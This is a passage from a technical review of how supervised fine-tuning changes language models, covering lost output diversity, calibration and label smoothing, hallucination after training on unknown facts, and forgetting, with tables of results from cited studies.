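If SFT makes a model both more accurate and less varied, it can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, observed this when they fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems. They trained the model to answer without showing its working, and tested it on 500 other problems after each pass through the data.

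| Passes through the data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls only when we average over several problems. On a single problem, a model that answers correctly with probability $p$ has a pass@k of $1 - (1-p)^k$, which rises whenever $p$ does. Chen, Raventós and colleagues give an example with two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, so its average success rate is 50 percent however many samples it draws. Another model solves each problem with probability 0.1 per sample. Its pass@1 is 10 percent, but its success rate reaches 52 percent with seven samples and approaches 100 percent with more.

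The figures in the table suggest that the real model's successes became concentrated in the same way. After one epoch, pass@1 was 4.4 percent, which would have given a pass@16 of 51 percent if the model had been equally likely to solve every problem. The actual pass@16 was 30.0 percent. After four epochs, pass@1 was 7.4 percent, which would have given a pass@16 of 71 percent on the same assumption, but the actual value was 22.9 percent. The gap therefore widened from 21 to 48 percentage points.

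Chen, Raventós and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. As training continued, the model gave increasing probability to its most likely answer, but only a small proportion of its highly confident answers were right. When a wrong answer has high probability, drawing more samples mostly repeats it. Easy training problems did the most harm. Near the end of the first pass through the training data, an update on the easiest problems would already have lowered the chance of finding correct answers by repeated sampling, even though the model had not yet trained on those problems.

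They describe minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising pass@1 on the training set. With one answer per training problem, both are optimal when that answer has probability 1. On new problems the two goals differ. The first model in their example gives the second problem's answer no probability, so its NLL is infinite. The second model has a loss of 2.303 nats on each problem, so its expected loss is lower, and it also does better with many samples. The decline in pass@k is therefore better explained by fitting a limited set of training answers too closely, and doesn't show that NLL rewards narrow guessing in general.

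This experiment is also an extreme case, because a model that answers competition problems without working through them is mostly guessing. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, found the same pattern in models that reason before answering. Pass@1 improved during SFT while pass@k fell rapidly, as the models converged on one line of reasoning and one final answer per problem. Neither RL nor training on the model's own solutions restored pass@k, but combining the weights of different models looked promising.

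Less variety also makes majority voting less useful, because a vote among near-identical answers adds little information. Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most common of 16 answers on GSM8K raised accuracy by 24 percentage points for the Olmo 3 base model but by only 0.4 for the final Think model. Think had little room for improvement, so they also compared two models that each solved about 49 percent of a set of algebra problems. The one whose correct solutions were twice as varied gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

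### How a mode-covering loss can narrow output

A mode-covering loss can narrow a model's output because the modes it covers are those of the fine-tuning data, and a base model produces many other types of response. Suppose a base model continues a question in ten equally likely ways, six of which are not answers but other text, such as further questions. If the fine-tuning data contain the other four in equal shares, a model that learned them perfectly would give each a probability of 0.25. Its effective number of responses, which is *e* raised to the entropy, would fall from 10 to 4, but it would still produce all four answers. If the data instead contained one answer 97 percent of the time and the other three 1 percent each, the perfect model's effective number would be about 1.2. It would still cover all four answers, because each would have the same probability as in the data.

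Apple researchers Springer, Advani and colleagues similarly argue in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that SFT biases a model towards low-entropy fine-tuning data at the expense of the much more varied pretraining distribution. They also found that larger models lose more variety in meaning. This is consistent with the explanation above, since a larger model can match narrow data more closely.

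The second SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct is stronger evidence that the loss can make answers more varied as well as less. Before this stage, the model had already lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity. SFT on another two million examples, from broader data, restored 40 percent of the lost diversity on the typical task. If maximum likelihood always reduced variety, this stage should have reduced it further.

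### Which causes the experiments separate

Narrow training data is the best-supported cause. In addition to the Olmo 3 result, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) found in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* that fine-tuning on synthetic data from several sources preserved more of the variety in a model's output. Many SFT datasets consist of responses from one or two models, and these responses tend to be uniform in style even when the prompts are varied. Karouzos and colleagues advise against using so few sources when diversity matters. However, the two Olmo 3 datasets also differed in their tasks and in whether they included reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of sources.

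The fall in pass@256 from 65.2 to 44.5 percent over four passes suggests that repeating the data makes the loss of variety worse, but the loss can occur without repetition. Klypa and Cherednichenko's models saw each Alpaca example only once, and their answers still became much less varied. During a single pass, the model moves, on average, towards the distribution the data came from, so this result suggests that narrow data are also a cause.

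Datasets with one response per prompt should add to the narrowing, because the model can then reach the lowest possible training loss only by assigning all the probability to that response. Ren and Sutherland's experiment, in which good paraphrases of the target became less probable over repeated passes, fits this prediction. None of the studies above tests it cleanly. A clean test would compare training on one response to each of many prompts with training on several responses to each of fewer prompts, keeping the source and the total number of examples the same.

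Klypa and Cherednichenko propose that models also lose variety because they neglect rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forget what they learned in pretraining. Their evidence is that two other losses left models more varied than cross-entropy did. Focal loss gives more weight to poorly predicted examples, and GEM is meant to limit forgetting. On short instructions, Mistral-12B's Self-BLEU, which is lower when answers are more varied, was 29.3 with focal loss, 27.7 with GEM and 44.5 with cross-entropy. These results are hard to interpret because both losses also discourage very confident predictions, which could increase variety even in a model that had learned the rare patterns perfectly and forgotten nothing. Counting how often a known rare pattern appears in the output would be a more direct test.

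Some of the lost variety was mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety of all 16 answers with the variety of the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. If training had only removed errors, the correct answers would have stayed as varied as before. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted, so most of the narrowing came from correct answers becoming more alike. The proportion was 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, 38 percent on one programming benchmark and under 10 percent on another, HumanEval. Even on HumanEval, Think's correct programs were similar in structure. These estimates cover all of post-training, so we cannot attribute the losses to SFT alone.

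### When less variety is the aim

When a question has one right answer, developers want the model to stop giving wrong ones. The same applies to many steps within a longer answer. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) give the example of finding the area of a rectangle with sides of 5 and 3. The model can introduce the solution in several ways, but once it has written "5 × 3 =", only 15 is correct. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model with an added term that encouraged variety at every token and then applied RL, its average score on eight mathematics benchmarks was 35.1, slightly below the 35.7 for ordinary SFT followed by RL. Encouraging variety only where the model was uncertain raised the score to 37.7.

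*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) similarly describes how the effect of narrower output depends on the task. It can help in programming, because models produce efficient solutions more often, but it is harmful when a model writes only positive reviews of books that divided readers or declines to present a range of opinions.

In creative writing, developers may have to choose between variety and quality. The Olmo 3 base model's 16 stories per prompt were about as varied as 6.9 entirely different stories, as measured by embeddings. The fully trained Think and Instruct models' 16 stories were about as varied as 2.6, but a language model acting as judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. The trained models are probably better for someone who wants one story, but a writer looking for ideas might prefer the base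 model's wider range.

The same trade-off arises within the training pipeline. If SFT is the last stage and users will see a single response, the developers may want to narrow the output to the best type of answer. But if RL follows, it cannot reward a solution that SFT has made too improbable to appear in the model's samples.

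## Does the model's confidence still match its accuracy?

A model that has narrowed to a favourite answer gives it more often, which does no harm if the answer is also right more often. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. In theory, minimising NLL should calibrate a model, and base models are well calibrated in many tests. Fine-tuned models are often overconfident, but the evidence conflicts on how much of this comes from SFT.

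### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
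|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 24 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. The model's average confidence is 0.76 and its overall accuracy is 0.70. This difference of 0.06 is smaller than the ECE because the model is underconfident in the middle bin and overconfident in the other two. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the ECE only if they fall in the same bin.

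A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence isn't useful. A second model that also got 70 of the questions right, with a confidence of 0.7 in every answer, would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score, here the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), would be 0.21, which is worse than the first model's 0.186. Some studies measure only whether more confident answers tend to be better. A model can score perfectly on this measure even if all its confidences are far too high.

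### Three kinds of confidence

In a multiple-choice test, one token such as "B" can be the whole answer, and its probability serves as the model's confidence. Token probabilities are harder to interpret for open questions, because the model splits the probability of one answer among wordings such as "Paris." and "It's Paris".

Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers avoids this problem. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and counted the model as correct if that group had the right answer. If 35 of the 50 responses name Paris, the confidence is 0.7 regardless of their wording.

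Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "very high". This statement is generated text, so SFT trains it directly only if the target responses contain such statements. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the best calibration when SFT trained stated confidence on both right and wrong responses, but reasoning and answers only on right ones.

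### Why minimising the loss should calibrate a model

Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on some set of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. Scaling down the probability of every response in the model's favourite group of responses until the group's total is 0.6, and scaling up all other responses to compensate, would lower the expected loss by 0.023 nats per response. If a model has already reached its lowest expected loss, no such improvement is possible.

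More generally, take questions on which the model has confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$. Multiply the probability of every response in the favourite group by $e^\tau$, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The expected loss changes by

$$\ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $c - a$, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss unless confidence equals accuracy, in which case no value of $\tau$ does. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping responses, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its expected loss. They also prove a version for models that are only nearly calibrated.

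"Right" in this theorem means that the response in the data belongs to the group to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model trained on text that often repeats a misconception could therefore be calibrated to that text but still overconfident about the truth.

The rest of the theory is a conjecture with partial proofs. It assumes that training finds any improvement the model can easily learn, and that this adjustment is one of them. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris less likely as a final answer it has to change the probabilities of the first token. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely it is to answer Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such estimates at each point in the response, the adjustment requires only a small addition to the model. Estimating the final answer should be feasible for a short factual question. It is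 much harder when the model needs many lines of reasoning first, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration there.

They tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. When base models reasoned before answering mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others.

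In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was good where the add-on learned to make this prediction well and poor elsewhere.

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the theory predicts calibration after SFT too, but not after training with other objectives. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this on three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained with SFT, and one trained with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated. These results agree with the theory, but they come from a single family of checkpoints.

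### Overconfidence after SFT alone

In other experiments, SFT itself damaged calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, reported that several open models became overconfident after instruction tuning, as measured on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows results from a follow-up by Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. It compares the ECE of base models on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, with that of the same models after SFT on either of two instruction datasets and no later training.

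| Model | Base | SFT on OpenHermes | SFT on Tulu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |

Calibration error rose after SFT in all six cases. It also rose in four of six on MMLU-ProX, a benchmark in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. It fell in the other two, both Mistral-7B runs, from 0.150 to about 0.13, while accuracy rose from 24 percent to 28 percent in one run and 31 percent in the other. On questions in Yoruba, a language absent from the SFT data, confidence rose but accuracy stayed the same.

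Both papers attribute the damage to the difference between the SFT data and the test questions. They rely on a theorem by Oh and colleagues (2024), which puts an upper limit on a model's calibration error on data from a different distribution than its training data. The limit is lower when the model's internal features are less redundant, and earlier studies had found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. The argument gives a possible cause but does not establish it, because a higher limit does not necessarily mean a larger error, and the theorem assumes a much simpler model than a transformer.

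### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot target with one that spreads a small share of the probability over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and a smoothing rate $\beta$, the observed token's target probability is $1 - \beta + \beta/K$ and every other token's is $\beta/K$. For $\beta = 0.1$ and $K = 100{,}000$, these are about 0.9 and one in a million.

When a context has a single observed continuation, label smoothing keeps the gap between the target's logit and the others from growing without limit, because the loss is lowest at a gap of 13.7. Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned three base models on three datasets with and without smoothing at a rate of 0.1. On MMLU, the ECE changed as follows.

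| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 data | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. Smoothing also lowered the error of every fine-tuned model in the multilingual experiments. On GlobalMMLU, it brought Gemma2-2B's error slightly below that of its base model.

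Label smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies. Among three Llama 3 models fine-tuned on the same data, the improvement was clear at 8 billion parameters and much smaller at 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to the shorter vector from which a small model's final layer computes the logits. A shorter vector limits how far apart the logits can be, and a larger vocabulary spreads the remaining probability over more tokens. Such a model cannot become very confident, so there is little overconfidence for smoothing to correct.

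Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this account well. It has a small vector and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, but it gained the most from smoothing. Huang, Lu and Zeng point out that Gemma2 models cap the size of their logits, and argue that this allows overconfidence. But by their formula, smaller logits should make high confidence harder to reach.

Label smoothing also changes which distribution minimizes the loss. At a smoothing rate of 0.1, the ideal model matches a mixture of 90 percent data distribution and 10 percent uniform noise, so the loss is not proper. It improves calibration by counteracting overconfidence that has some other cause. In text sampled from the ideal model, about one token in ten would be drawn at random from the vocabulary. Always choosing the most probable token would avoid this, and real training may stop well short of the ideal. But the benchmarks in these experiments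 only compare the probabilities of given options, so they would not detect any harm to sampled text.

Label smoothing can also use more memory. Efficient implementations of the ordinary loss save memory by relying on the one-hot target, but smoothing needs the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For a batch of 8,192 tokens with Gemma2-2B, a standard implementation of the smoothed loss used 28,000 megabytes. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote an implementation that used 1,164 megabytes.

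### Released chat models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six released chat models with their base versions on MMLU. It tests the chat models both with the chat template and with the plain prompt used for the base models. The table gives the ECE, based on the probabilities of the answer letters.

| Model | Base | Released, plain prompt | Released, chat template |
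|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

With the same prompts, post-training added 0.131 to the error on average. The template added another 0.027, so it is a minor cause. As with diversity, these figures don't isolate the effect of SFT, because the released models have had later training too.

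Results for stated confidence depend on which options researchers ask the model to rate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn. The released Llama 3.1 8B had an error of 0.649 with the plain prompt, compared with 0.348 for its base model. Proskurina and colleagues asked for a percentage only for the option the model had chosen. In all nine of their comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models, the error of token probabilities was higher in the tuned model, but the error of stated confidence was lower in six.

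Much of this contrast probably comes from which answers the model is asked to rate. A model that always states 90 percent confidence has a calibration error of 0.65 when three quarters of the options it rates are wrong, but 0.08 when it rates only its own choices and 82 percent of them are right. In Proskurina and colleagues' test on school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence rose from 49 to 90 percent, while its accuracy stayed at 82 percent. Its calibration error fell from 0.330 to 0.085, largely because the base model was so underconfident.

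Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that confidence depends on whose answer the model appears to be judging. They placed identical answers in either the model's own turn or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the calibration error without retraining.

### Test questions, repeated passes and training stage

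The theory concerns the distribution on which the model was trained, which helps reconcile these findings. Pretraining text is so broad that a base model may behave as if it had trained on trivia and exam questions too. An SFT dataset is narrower, and SFT changes the probabilities of the letters A to D on an MMLU question only as a side effect of updates made for other prompts. The choice of dataset makes a large difference. Without smoothing, Llama3-8B had an error of 0.113 after SFT on Alpaca and 0.038 after SFT on OpenHermes.

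Repeated passes also weaken the theoretical guarantee. Lowering confidence might reduce the loss on new questions but raise it on examples the model has already trained on. In the earlier example with a single observed answer, training moved the model's probability of A to 0.98, although the true probability was 0.5, so confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.48.

Nakkiran and colleagues give a similar reason why many image classifiers are overconfident. Developers often keep training a classifier while its classification errors fall, even if its loss on test images rises. Developers of language models, however, usually stop pretraining before the test loss rises. SFT resembles classifier training when developers make many passes over the data and choose a checkpoint by its benchmark score.

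*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how SFT affects how well twelve confidence scores rank outputs by quality, using six models on translation, question answering and mathematics. The ranking got worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104, but this split deserves little weight. Average token probability and average token entropy usually changed by almost equal amounts in opposite directions, such as +0.626 and −0.638 for one model on question answering. Entropy is high when confidence is low, so the opposite signs may only reflect whether the study treated a high value of each score as high or low confidence.

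Average token probabilities tended to rise with each training pass, whether or not the outputs improved. Between the first pass and the end of training, Llama 3.1 8B's confidence rose without a matching gain in quality on 51 percent of reading-comprehension questions, while the reverse happened on 12 percent. Flan-T5 was an exception on translation, where it mostly became underconfident.

The Mistral-7B checkpoints suggest that later training stages may account for much of the overconfidence of chat models. Comparing the errors of Huang, Lu and Zeng's SFT-only models with those of the released models would not give a reliable estimate of how much, because the two groups differ in model version, SFT data and prompt as well as in later training.

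Differences in how researchers measured confidence may also explain some of the conflict. Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement among answers to open questions, while the studies that found SFT damaged calibration used probabilities on multiple-choice tests. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would fine-tune one base model for one pass and for several, then measure both kinds of confidence on new prompts from the SFT distribution and on an outside benchmark. If the theory is right, calibration should degrade least after one pass, on the SFT distribution.

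### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Even a calibrated model can state falsehoods. If its best guess about where a town lies has a probability of 0.3, such guesses are wrong seven times in ten. A model trained only on responses that name a place will name one anyway, because the loss raises the probability of "I don't know" only when the target responses include it. Many researchers therefore suspected that SFT on facts absent from pretraining would teach models to hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods).

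Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran an early controlled test with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the base model questions such as "Where is Paris located?" many times each, with different worked examples in the prompt. If it never answered a question correctly, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training data.

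The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and the unknown facts had seriously reduced its accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5 percent at its best checkpoint and 25.8 percent after 50 passes. On test questions that the base model had always answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that early stopping avoids most of the damage.

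They also found that facts the base model only sometimes got right were better training data than facts it always got right. A model trained on the first kind scored 43.6 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for one trained on the second, mainly because it did better on other facts that the base model only sometimes got right.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy on known facts outside the training data reached 93 percent within two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, so the drop came from learning the unknown facts rather than from further training.

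Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented places, then counted wrong answers to questions the models could once answer. There were far fewer of these errors when the places' names were random identifiers than when they resembled real names. At least for this kind of error, this favours interference between similar facts over a learned habit of answering regardless of knowledge, because that habit should form whatever the new facts are about. The experiments didn't measure whether the models' confidence in those answers fell as well.

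Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first updates only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. It kept accuracy on the untrained known facts at 93 percent, but the model learned only 1 percent of the new facts, so this remedy suits developers who want to teach a format or a style. The second adds a penalty for moving away from the output distribution of a copy of the model saved after one pass over known facts. With this penalty, the model learned the new facts almost as well as before, and accuracy on the untrained known facts fell only 2 points from its peak. Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, where factual accuracy fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary SFT, 1.7 with the penalty and 0.9 with attention-only training.

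Early stopping may offer less protection when every fact of some type is new. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a model about some of these people through further pretraining, so that they controlled which of these facts it knew. They then fine-tuned it for three passes on questions about all four attributes. When every training fact about one attribute was new, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata also fell, but by less.

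The share of new facts mattered less than whether the model also saw known facts of the same type. For example, a few new facts about universities did much more damage if the dataset contained no known facts about universities. After training on new facts, the model also gave less attention to the person's name in the question. Dang and colleagues suggest that this made it rely too much on the surrounding words. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of this attention and substantially reduced the errors.

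## How much earlier behaviour is lost, and what predicts it?

The SFT loss has no term for prompts outside the dataset, so training can make a model worse at tasks it could already do. This decline from its performance before fine-tuning is called forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT lowered scores on general abilities, such as following instructions and understanding several languages, by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Other experiments found almost no forgetting.

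In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen described "catastrophic interference" in small neural networks, which lost what they had learned from one task when they trained on another. OpenAI found a similar problem in 2022 with InstructGPT, which did worse on some standard benchmarks after learning to follow instructions. This decline became known as the "alignment tax". *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the term for losses in specialised reasoning and for increased hallucination.

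A lower benchmark score can have three causes. The model may have lost knowledge, so that no prompt produces the right answer. Its default behaviour may have changed, so that it answers in another format or ignores an instruction it used to follow. Or it may still have an ability that the test's prompt no longer elicits, in which case a different prompt or brief retraining will recover it.

Most studies report only the score. For example, Chen, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles and found that its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, fell from 41.6 percent to zero. This could happen whether the model had lost the ability to converse or had started treating every request as a puzzle. Dang and colleagues' experiment with invented people gives clearer evidence of recovery. Including a few known facts near the end of training removed many of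 the errors, so the facts the model had been getting wrong could not have been lost completely.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some recovery. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) points out that a model pretrained on a large corpus probably already has some capabilities relevant to a new task. Fine-tuning may therefore change which capability the model uses, for instance by teaching it to rely on a superficial cue that happens to work on the training data.

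### Which abilities fall most

Skills a model learns late in training seem to be the most easily lost. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models on documents containing new information. They computed the NLL over every token of each document instead of training on prompt-response pairs. The table shows Qwen-2.5-7B's scores before and after training on 5,000 invented news passages.

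| Benchmark | Base model | Instruction-tuned | After the news passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Multi-step stories (MuSR) | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |

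The three benchmark scores that had risen most in post-training also fell most afterwards. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 for this model and between 0.56 and 0.98 for the other three. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. The correlations are somewhat inflated because the instruction-tuned model's score is used to calculate both the gain and the loss, so an error in that score shifts both in the same direction. Training on plain documents may also push the model back towards continuing text, which SFT on prompts and responses would not do.

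SFT can undo a model's recent gains even in the subject it trains on. In Fu, Chen and colleagues' *SRFT* (2025), RL raised Qwen-2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 34.0 to 49.4 percent. SFT on mathematical solutions then lowered it to 37.4 percent, although the same kind of SFT had raised the base model's accuracy to 47.3 percent. The target solutions came from other models and were probably better than the base model's own, but not better than those the model could write after RL.

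### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made the most influential attempt to predict forgetting, in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either SFT or RL. For SFT, they used mathematical solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers written by GPT-4o, and kept only responses with the correct final answer. The RL runs used the same prompts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction-following and programming.

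A method can appear to forget more simply because it has learned more, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new and old performance that each method could reach. At equal accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier performance, while the SFT models lost much of theirs. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large losses on other tasks. Similarly, a 7-billion-parameter robot model trained to pick up a can was worse at opening and closing drawers after SFT than after RL.

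They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best was the KL divergence between the starting model $p_0$ and the fine-tuned model $p$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

They call this the forward KL, but it compares two models. SFT minimises a different divergence, with the data distribution in place of $p_0$.

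Testing many predictors required hundreds of complete training runs, so the researchers built a small substitute task called ParityMNIST. A simple network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 6, any even digit is correct. They pretrained the network on this task and on classifying images of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digit task alone and measured its accuracy on clothing. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve explains.

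| Change between starting and fine-tuned network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the starting network's answers | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the fine-tuned network's answers | 0.93 |
| Total variation between answer distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |

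In the language models, the first of these measures had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating both the divergence and the accuracy. They do not explain how a large shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

Another test measured how closely the internal representations of an SFT model and an RL model of similar accuracy matched those of the starting model on random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. SFT had therefore changed more than the format of the model's answers, though a changed representation can still contain the old knowledge.

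### The same loss with different labels

RL and SFT differ in both their losses and their training responses, so the comparison above doesn't show which difference causes the forgetting. ParityMNIST allowed a cleaner test because it is simple enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to calculate an "oracle" labelling, the always-correct label distribution closest to the starting network's own. They removed the wrong labels from the network's distribution and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

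Suppose the starting network gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02 for an image of an even digit. The three labellings below are all completely correct, but some are much farther from the network's starting distribution than others.

| Labels for even digits | KL divergence of the labels from the network, in nats |
|---|---|
| always 0 | 1.71 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 1.02 |
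| all five even labels, equally often (the oracle) | 0.11 |

In the experiment, SFT with either of the first two labellings caused more forgetting than RL, while SFT on the oracle labels caused less. Only the labels differed between the SFT runs, so the extra forgetting in this setting came from targets that made the network change its answers more than the task required, not from the NLL loss by itself. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) similarly attributes many of SFT's reported limits to the design of the data rather than to maximum likelihood, based on experiments on generalisation.

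The loss still matters in that it trains the model to match the whole distribution of labels, including arbitrary choices such as always answering 0, whereas a reward for correct parity lets the model keep favouring the correct answers it already favoured. Nobody can calculate the oracle for open-ended text, because there are too many correct responses to list, so the result has been shown only in a toy task.

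### How a preferred wording can produce wrong answers

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how copying an arbitrary choice among correct answers can lead a model to give wrong ones, using a setup simple enough to analyse exactly. Each prompt is a vector $x$ whose correct answer has one of two meanings, such as yes or no, and each meaning can be worded in the same number of ways. The teacher who writes the SFT targets always gives the right meaning but may favour some wordings.

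The model computes the score of wording $a$ as $w_a \cdot x$ and answers with the highest-scoring wording. Liang and colleagues split each weight vector $w_a$ into $\alpha$, the average over all wordings with the same meaning, and $\beta_a$, the wording's own deviation from that average. The model then answers "yes" when

$$(\alpha_{\text{yes}} - \alpha_{\text{no}}) \cdot x \;+\; \max_{a \in \text{yes}} \beta_a \cdot x \;-\; \max_{a \in \text{no}} \beta_a \cdot x \;>\; 0$$

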